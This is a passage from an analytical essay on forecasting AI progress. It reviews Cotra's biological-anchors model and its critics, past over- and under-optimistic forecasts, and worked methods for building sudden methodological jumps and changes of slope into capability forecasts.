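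Cotra based her allowance for algorithmic progress mainly on one study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a fixed image test, but not yet on the compute needed for transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any of the other three main parts.

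### Does a change of method void the estimate?

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Only the first follows a regular trend. The other two can change the date by any amount, so he thinks a careful estimate of the first is worth very little.

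He also saw no reason for engineers to need as much computation as biology did. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, accepted much of the criticism but read the estimate as a rough upper limit. If today's methods would succeed by some date given enough compute, a better method can only bring that date forward. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* makes the same point in answer to Yudkowsky.

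Readers of the exchange disagreed about how useful such a limit is. One argued that if a student could soon afford to rerun all of evolution for $1,000, anyone who learned this should expect AGI sooner. Another answered that programmers often find a way to cut an algorithm's computation by a factor of ten, but a ten-billion-fold cut almost always comes from a different kind of algorithm, whose computing needs are unrelated to the original figure. On this view, a limit that far away doesn't help anyone decide whether to expect AGI in 2030 or 2050.

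Karnofsky's reading also assumes that today's methods could do the task with enough compute. That assumption can be false, since a perceptron can't learn exclusive-or however much compute it is given. The assumption is safer for evolution, which did produce intelligence, but the affordable estimates in Cotra's model assume that neural networks trained roughly as they are today can produce it too.

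### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander judges that Cotra's forecast was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI puts the figure at 3.0.

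Alexander takes his numbers from John Crox, who checked a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. All the inputs together imply growth in effective compute of 3.6-fold a year in the forecasts and 10.7-fold in reality. To see what each error costs, suppose AGI needs 10³⁵ operations, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, and that growth never slows:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to close the gap |
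|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 22 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 18 |
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 3.0-fold (actual) | 13 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 3.0-fold (actual) | 12 |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error in the growth rate. Cotra's own median was later than the top row implies, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030.

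Some of that error came from Cotra's caution. A halving time of 16 months means a 1.7-fold gain a year, so her forecast would have been more accurate if she had used her source's figure unchanged. Her adjustment explains roughly a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. The rest comes from using AlexNet's old score, an easy target by 2019, to predict progress at the frontier.

The figure of 3.0 is uncertain, and other estimates run from 1.6 to 20. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the saving appears only as training runs get larger, so part of what Alexander counts as better algorithms may result from the spending that Cotra predicted correctly.

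More basically, it is too early to call the forecast wrong, because AGI does not exist yet. Alexander is comparing a 2020 forecast with what people expect in 2026, and those expectations may be better informed, but they are not an outcome. So far, only the forecast of the inputs can be checked against what happened.

Neither side did as well on those inputs as its supporters might like. Alexander had understood Yudkowsky to predict a change of method large enough to make "effective compute" meaningless, and he sees none since 2020. He thinks reasoning models bent the trend, but too little to have caused the forecasting error. Yudkowsky had also argued that if the current method was going to take until the 2050s, people would look for better ones, so AGI should come sooner either way. His conclusion looks right so far, but because the current method improved faster than Cotra expected, not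 because anyone replaced it.

Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had spotted the weakness by 2022. He complained that Cotra used a single number for the rate of algorithmic progress when she should have used a range. A range with the same best guess would have raised her estimated chance of AGI by the early 2030s.

### Forecasts that came too early

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec used much the same reasoning as Cotra but erred in the other direction. He scaled up from the retina, the brain circuitry scientists understood best, to estimate that the whole brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time.

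The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. Yudkowsky dates it to 2008, though Japan's Earth Simulator was already running at 3.6 × 10¹³ operations a second in 2002. The intelligence didn't follow, because nobody knew what program to run. Without that method, the forecast was too early, which is the failure Yudkowsky's three factors predict.

Even with modern methods, Moravec's computer would not have been enough. Training GPT-3 took at least 10²³ operations, which would take more than 300 years at his computer's 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but not to train one. So the lack of a method explains only part of his error, and it isn't clear which part.

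Self-driving cars are a harder case for the argument about new methods, because the new method arrived and the forecasts still failed. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that autumn, and neural networks soon made cars much better at recognising what was around them. In 2016, Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

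Waymo, formerly Google's car project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Ford closed its self-driving effort in 2022. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities. Tesla began a small service in Austin that June, with an employee in each car. Brin's forecast was about three years too early for that part of Phoenix and much further off for the general public.

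The industry spent many billions of dollars on self-driving cars, and its main difficulty was reliability rather than money. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that a company would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death to show, from deaths alone, that its cars were no worse than human drivers. American driving causes about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 5% chance of covering that distance without one (e^(−2.75 × 1.09) ≈ 0.05). An impressive demonstration over a few thousand miles provides almost no evidence about accidents that rare.

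These statements came mostly from people with cars or shares to sell, and they gave dates without probabilities, so they are poor evidence of what a careful forecaster would have said. They do show that a better method can make an impossible task almost possible, and that the task can then stay almost possible for a decade.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025, is a more careful forecast. They gave numbers that others could check, and in early 2026 they graded the first year and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They had expected agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by the middle of 2025. The best score was about 75% that summer and 81% in November.

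The scenario put AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months and happen in March 2028. That is a fairly small error for AI forecasting, though one year of results isn't enough to tell whether the delay will grow or shrink. Several of the authors had also said that they personally expected AGI later than in the scenario, so they already expected some delay.

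Scored questions show no clear general bias toward expecting AI progress to be too fast or too slow. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed forecasts it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, of which 69 had resolved. It cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Only a month after that analysis, Hypermind's crowd made its forecast for MATH, which proved far too low.

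### How far the causes come apart

We can blame a forecast's miss on a new method only if we know what the old method would have scored with the money actually spent. For 2022, those scores are PaLM's 8.8% on MATH and Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU. With the old method, the crowd's forecast would have been only a few points off on each benchmark.

Nothing comparable exists for the olympiad. OpenAI published neither its training method nor its costs, and Wei credited both general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. General language models beat the Winograd test soon after the deadline in the forecast that Yudkowsky collected in 2017. New methods and larger budgets both contributed, and nobody has tried to measure how much each did.

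It is easier to tell that a forecast was too cautious when the relevant information was already public. Hypermind's MMLU forecast for 2023 was below what two published models implied, and the superforecasters' first MATH forecast gave almost no probability to scores above one that Minerva had nearly reached. Reading the latest papers would have helped these forecasters more than any theory about unknown methods.

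The forecasts that were too low also overlap. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad all tested language models over the same few years, and many of the same methods raised all four scores, so they are closer to one or two observations than to four. The forecasts that were too early are more varied, covering robots, cars and carbon capture, but hardly anyone attached probabilities to the most famous of them. That leaves too few independent cases to say how often a new method makes a forecast wrong, or whether forecasts are more often too late because a new method arrived than too early because none did.

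## Ways to allow for unknown methods in a forecast

The record of past forecasts is too small to show how often a new method will make a forecast wrong. Forecasters still have to choose numbers, and some ways of choosing them are clearly better than others.

### Adding jumps to a trend

Suppose a capability index has risen by 15 points a year for a long time. Some of the rise came from new methods that each added 10 points at once, and one arrived every five years on average. These jumps therefore contributed 2 of the 15 points a year, and steady progress contributed the other 13.

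Over the next three years, steady progress will add 39 points. The expected number of jumps is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If jumps arrive at random, the chance of exactly n of them is e^(−0.6) × 0.6ⁿ/n!, which gives:

| Jumps in three years | Chance | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 39 points |
| One | 33% | 49 points |
| Two or more | 12% | 59 points or higher |

The average of these outcomes is 45 points, the same as the plain trend predicts, so treating jumps separately changes only the spread. The most likely result is 39, six points below the trend line, and there is a 12% chance of at least 59, which the line alone does not show.

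Adding future jumps to the full trend of 15 points a year counts jumps twice, because past jumps already supplied 2 of those points. Over three years, this gives 45 + 6 = 51 points, which is 6 too high. The error grows by 2 points a year, reaching 20 points in a ten-year forecast. Adding jumps to the full trend makes sense only if the forecaster expects more or bigger jumps than in the past and can explain why.

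A short record can cause the opposite mistake. At 0.2 jumps a year, 37% of five-year periods contain no jump at all. The trend over such a period is 13 points a year, and a forecaster who simply extends it will be 2 points a year too low on average. It is safer to take out whatever jumps the record contains and put back the number she expects:

expected gain = years × (steady rate + jump rate × average size of a jump)

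It is hard to decide what counts as a jump. After allowing for steady progress, o1-mini's lead on Epoch's index in 2024 was a jump of about 5 points, but some scores on the index are uncertain by nearly that much. The average forecast doesn't depend on what the forecaster counts as a jump, though, if she adds back as much progress from jumps as she took out.

### Choosing the jump rate

In practice a forecaster would take the jump rate from a base rate. The answer then depends heavily on her reference class, meaning the past cases she treats as comparable. The surveys and lists from earlier sections give very different rates:

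| Reference class | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' robust jumps of over a century, all years pooled | 0.0002 | 0.06% |
| The same jumps, with equal weight for each trend | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| Sempere's big jumps, in technologies that had one | 0.01 | 3% |
| Landmarks on the way to language models, since 1967 | 0.07 | 19% |
| The same landmarks, since 2010 | 0.21 | 47% |

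These rates differ largely because they count different events. At 15 points a year, a century of progress is 1,500 points, while the 10-point jump in the example equals eight months of progress. A survey of jumps equal to a century of progress therefore gives almost no evidence about how often eight-month jumps happen. The list of landmarks is closer in subject, but it omits how much progress each one brought.

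The index's history is the most relevant reference class and the smallest. Between March 2023 and September 2026 the index had one plausible jump, when reasoning models arrived. With one event in three and a half years, a standard 95% interval for the rate of jumps runs from 0.007 to 1.6 a year, so the chance of another jump within three years could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

A forecaster can combine a small class with a broad one by treating the broad class as extra years of observation. The landmarks since 1967 arrived about once every 14 years. Adding one event in 14 years to the small class's one event in 3.5 years gives two events in 17.5 years, or 0.11 a year, which implies a 29% chance of an event within three years. Counting the broad class twice lowers this only to 25%. But if the forecaster uses Sempere's technologies instead, with one big jump in 88 years, the chance drops to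 6%. So the choice of broad class matters much more here than its weight.

A forecaster has to choose a reference class by judgment, not calculation. She can look for cases with a similar measure, jumps of a similar size and a similar number of people working on the problem, and she should choose them before she sees what forecast they produce. She should also run the forecast with several classes. If a decision would be the same at 6% and at 47%, it can be made without settling which class is best.

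She should also include her uncertainty about the rate in the forecast. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35 jumps a year, which still averages 0.2, the chance of no jump in three years rises from 55% to 61%, and the chance of two or more rises from 12% to 15%. Over ten years, the chance of no jump rises much more, from 14% to 32%.

### Widening the range in both directions

Uncertainty has to grow with the forecast's horizon. With a known rate of 0.2, the standard deviation from jumps alone is 7.7 points after three years and 14 after ten. With the uncertain rate, those figures rise to 9 and 21. Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts widen in the same way. Sood and colleagues found that waits are irregular, which is a reason to keep even short forecasts wide.

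A change of slope has to be calculated differently, because its effect builds up over time. If methods that each raise the slope by Δ points a year arrive at a rate of r a year, the expected extra gain after T years is rΔT²/2. For example, a 5% yearly chance of a method that raises the slope by 8 points a year, about the size of the change in 2024, adds an expected 1.8 points over three years and 20 over ten. The jumps in the earlier example add 6 and 20 points over the same periods, so jumps matter more in short forecasts and changes of slope matter more beyond ten years. This gain can be added to a forecast that extends the latest slope without counting anything twice, because a straight line includes no future changes of slope.

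A few forecasters have estimated how likely such a speed-up is. In a pilot study cited in the second *International AI Safety Report*, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%. If progress otherwise stays at its old rate, a 20% chance of this threefold speed-up raises the mean forecast of progress over those two years by 40%, and an 8% chance raises it by 16%, but neither changes the median forecast.

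New methods might also stop coming. Estimates by Ho and colleagues suggest roughly how much this would slow progress. On their scale, better methods raised the capability of leading models by 0.297 a year, and compute growing 4.1-fold a year raised it by 0.168 × ln 4.1 = 0.237. Methods therefore accounted for about 56% of the progress. Without new ones, an index that gains 15 points a year would gain 6.7, or 20 points over three years instead of 45. The loss might be smaller, because the advantage of some existing methods keeps growing with compute.

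If the forecaster gives this a 15% chance, the worked example becomes:

| Outcome over three years | Chance | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| New methods stop | 15% | 20 points |
| They continue, with no jump | 47% | 39 points |
| They continue, with one jump | 28% | 49 points |
| They continue, with two or more jumps | 10% | 59 points or higher |

The average falls from 45 to about 41. Unlike the jumps, this adjustment should be added to the trend, because the recent record of a field that is still advancing contains no such stop. The 15% is a guess, however, and a critic could fairly complain that wide ranges are an easy way to avoid ever being wrong. Publishing the probabilities answers this complaint by letting others score them.

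Even if progress is as likely to be faster than expected as slower, the range of possible dates extends further after the central estimate than before it. A goal 45 points away takes three years at 15 points a year. Doubling the speed brings it forward by a year and a half, while halving the speed delays it by three years. A forecast in *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is much more lopsided. Eli Lifland estimated when there would be an "automated coder", meaning AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. He put the 10% point in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90% point in 2085. Disappointing progress can therefore make a forecaster less certain. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its confidence might fall in that case, because growth in compute and staff will be slower further out and the same uncertainty would cover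 more years.

### Forecasting the ingredients separately

A forecaster can predict compute, spending and methods separately and combine the predictions, as Cotra did with biological anchors, instead of extending the outcome's own trend. This helps when one of these inputs is about to change. Suppose an index of AI capabilities has been rising 15 points a year, and the growth of compute (on a log scale) is about to halve. Progress will slow to 9 points a year if compute supplied 80% of the index's past gains, but only to 13.5 if it supplied 20%. Someone extending the index's trend would miss the slowdown in both cases.

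The drawback of forecasting each ingredient separately is that the forecaster needs an explicit number for methods, the ingredient people know least about. Published estimates of the efficiency gain from methods run from 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year. A range that wide makes the forecast useless unless she also requires the ingredients to reproduce past progress. A high estimate for methods then has to go with a low estimate of what each tenfold gain in efficiency is worth, so most of the uncertainty cancels as long as the mix of ingredients stays the same. The uncertainty returns when the mix changes, which is also when she most needs the separate forecast.

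Some models treat new methods as a product of research effort. According to the AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later GATE both divide AI research into many tasks, forecast how many of them AI will automate, and convert the resulting effort into more efficient software. This improves on a fixed yearly rate because the supply of methods can rise or fall with the number of researchers, human or artificial. But it assumes that effort turns into progress smoothly. More people working on backtracking search would have made it faster without necessarily discovering clause learning, and no setting for the average productivity of research can represent the difference between speeding up an old method and finding a new one.

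For a forecast of two or three years, extending the outcome trend is probably better, since spending and staffing rarely change enough in that time to justify the extra assumptions. For a longer forecast, the forecaster has to say what happens when growth in compute slows, because it can't continue at fourfold a year indefinitely.

### Early signs of a new method

A new method's first results can justify changing a forecast before the trend changes, even though they are often unimpressive. For example, Trinh and Le's modest score on Winograd schemas mattered mainly because a model trained only to predict text had reached it. How much a weak first version improves for the effort put into it is a better guide than its gap to the best existing result, which mostly reflects how long people have worked on the old method.

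Tests at several sizes can be even more informative. Suppose a new way of training is 0.5 times as efficient as the standard one at 10¹⁷ operations, 0.8 times at 10¹⁸, and 1.28 times at 10¹⁹. Anyone who ran only the first test would drop the new method. But its relative efficiency grows 1.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, and if that trend continued, it would be about 21 times as efficient as the standard method at 10²⁵. This is a very long extrapolation, and the figure would be about 6 if the true growth were 1.3-fold, or 82 if it were twofold. Any of these figures would be a good reason to run a larger test.

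Most results that look promising come to nothing, so a forecaster shouldn't treat each one as the next transformer. Suppose 2% of the new methods that attract attention turn out to be important, and that a growing advantage shows up in 80% of the important ones and 10% of the others. Finding a growing advantage then raises the chance that a method is important from 2% to 14%. These figures are invented, but with similar ones, a growing advantage would still justify only a closer look and a small adjustment, not a new central forecast.

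A proof that a limit can be overcome removes one reason for forecasting "never", but it does little to help predict when the limit will be overcome. A forecaster who relied on such a proof to learn about chain of thought would have learned about it late, because people were already using the method.

Yudkowsky raised two problems with any such list of signs. The first is that people usually can't tell which signs matter until they know what happened. The second is that a breakthrough depends on what the most knowledgeable people in a field know, not on average knowledge, so outsiders may see no signs while the results are still inside one laboratory. This second problem has grown as AI companies publish less.

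In a review of AGI forecasting for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect indicators at once. These include scores on tests designed to resist memorisation, the share of AI research that AI carries out, and whether capability still improves as training runs become more expensive. They want decision-makers to set concrete triggers for reconsidering their assumptions, such as AI completing multiweek software projects alone. But they warn against tying a fixed response to any threshold, because AI has passed many that once seemed remarkable and policy hardly changed. This is sensible advice for governments, but a forecaster can be stricter and write down in advance how much each result would change her probabilities.

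### The two-year question

One way to test someone who says a goal is far off is to ask for the least impressive thing they are very confident nobody can do in two years. Yudkowsky asked the panel this after most of them had agreed that AGI was very distant. After a silence, only two of them answered, rather tentatively. One gave the forecast about Winograd schemas, and the other named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them.

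Yudkowsky thought the silence was more revealing than the answers. Someone who can rule out a feat over ten years of unknown research should find it much easier to rule out lesser feats over two, and should have examples ready. He took the hesitation as a sign that the panel's confidence wasn't based on a model of future progress.

That inference is too quick, because a person can be sure that nobody will live on Pluto within ten years without being able to name the least impressive feat of spaceflight that can't be done within two. The question asks for the exact limit of what is possible, which is hard to find even for someone with good reasons to believe that a distant goal is beyond it. The panellists also had to answer at once, in public, with the head of DeepMind in the room. Yudkowsky joked that they knew DeepMind might start work on anything they named.

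The question works better when forecasters write down their answers and score them. Someone who believes AGI is decades away could list ten feats and give each a 95% chance of remaining undone in two years. If the ten are independent and her probabilities are right, there is only about a 1% chance that AI will achieve three or more. But the feats may not be independent, because one new method can make several possible at once, as language models did with a group of benchmarks. In that case, three wrong forecasts are weaker evidence about her general judgement, since they mostly reflect her failure to foresee one method.

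The panel's answer about Winograd schemas held for the two years, but AI solved them within months after that. The answer about dishes seems to have been safe by a wide margin, since in early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* still listed household work among the things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. The panellists' tone gave no sign of which answer would hold longer. Being right about what AI won't do within two years is therefore only a modest reason to trust someone's forecast for twenty.

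### What current forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project has the most explicit model. In its mid-2026 version, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to Epoch's index, and better software adds points at a rate that is constant for now. Together they currently add about 15 points a year. The model includes new methods in this steady growth, which speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. It has no separate term for a surprising discovery.

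The group now estimates when the automated coder will arrive in three ways: from METR's time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the third method, the excess speed-up (the speed-up minus one) grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that programmers currently work twice as fast with AI, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. If the current speed-up is only 1.04-fold, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives 44 months.

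Kokotajlo draws some confidence from all three routes giving similar dates. But the routes are less independent than they look, because the same few people chose the settings and all three feed into one model of compute and software. The group admits that it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views. All three routes also assume that methods will keep arriving as they have, so their agreement can't test that assumption. The dates can shift by more than a year in a few months, as Kokotajlo's median did when it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

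When the group's members adjust for what their model leaves out, they mostly forecast a later date for the automated coder. Lifland does so because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and he notes that the same instinct improved his forecast for the group's previous model. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. These adjustments go in the opposite direction from Karnofsky's argument that unknown methods can only make the date earlier. Both can be right, because a model of the current path leaves out other paths to the goal as well as obstacles on the current one. Obstacles probably matter more than unknown methods for a goal two years away, because an unknown method has much less time to arrive than it would for a goal twenty years away.

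AI Futures Project quotes Kokotajlo naming two plausible limits of current methods: the ability to keep learning after training and the amount of data that training needs. He doubts other supposed limits because deep learning has overcome so many in ten years. The group's dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically possible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it down would need to move the dates later.

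Epoch AI also mostly treats methods as a source of steady gains. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes models as becoming three times cheaper to develop each year through new training techniques and better data. A constant rate summarizes the past reasonably well, but it doesn't show whether the gains were many and small or few and large, and the width of a forecast's range depends on that.

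The *International AI Safety Report* uses a range of two- to sixfold a year for the same quantity, but one of its calculations is doubtful. Bengio and colleagues write that progress at the upper end could let developers match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Sixfold progress a year would reduce the compute needed about 1,300-fold in four years. A 10- to 100-fold reduction over the same period would take only about 1.8- to 3.2-fold progress a year.

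For capabilities, the report by Bengio and colleagues relies on four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios differ in large part in the supply of new methods. The stall could come from a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs, and the acceleration involves significant ones. Each scenario has a historical parallel, from airliners, whose speed levelled off after 1960, to DNA sequencing, where new techniques kept making progress faster. Few forecasts show so clearly that progress could be either slower or faster than expected. But Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible without giving probabilities, so no outcome within that range could count against their forecast.

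Some of the numbers the report does give are already out of date. It cites experts who gave AI an even chance of reaching 75% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had exceeded that score on the benchmark's hardest level. The report also assumes that time horizons will keep doubling every seven months, which would multiply them by about 116 in four years. Recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, which would multiply them by about 4,100 over the same period.

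Sarma and colleagues make no forecast. They object that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. But extrapolation can predict the average effect of breakthroughs, even though it can't predict any particular one. Sarma and colleagues also sort experts, partly by their assumptions about methods. "Scaling maximalists" think current designs are enough, with small improvements. "Paradigm shift advocates" expect to need new designs, which could arrive in the 2030s or after 2050. Some of these advocates also doubt that current AI could invent the new designs. If they are right, a model in which AI research speeds itself up would predict those designs too early.

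Sarma and colleagues advise treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and starting with measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as the ability to evaluate new systems. Getting the jump rate wrong then does less harm. But they also accept that some measures, such as strict near-term safety requirements, make sense only if AGI is close. A government deciding on those measures has to judge how likely that is, so it still needs an estimate of the jump rate.
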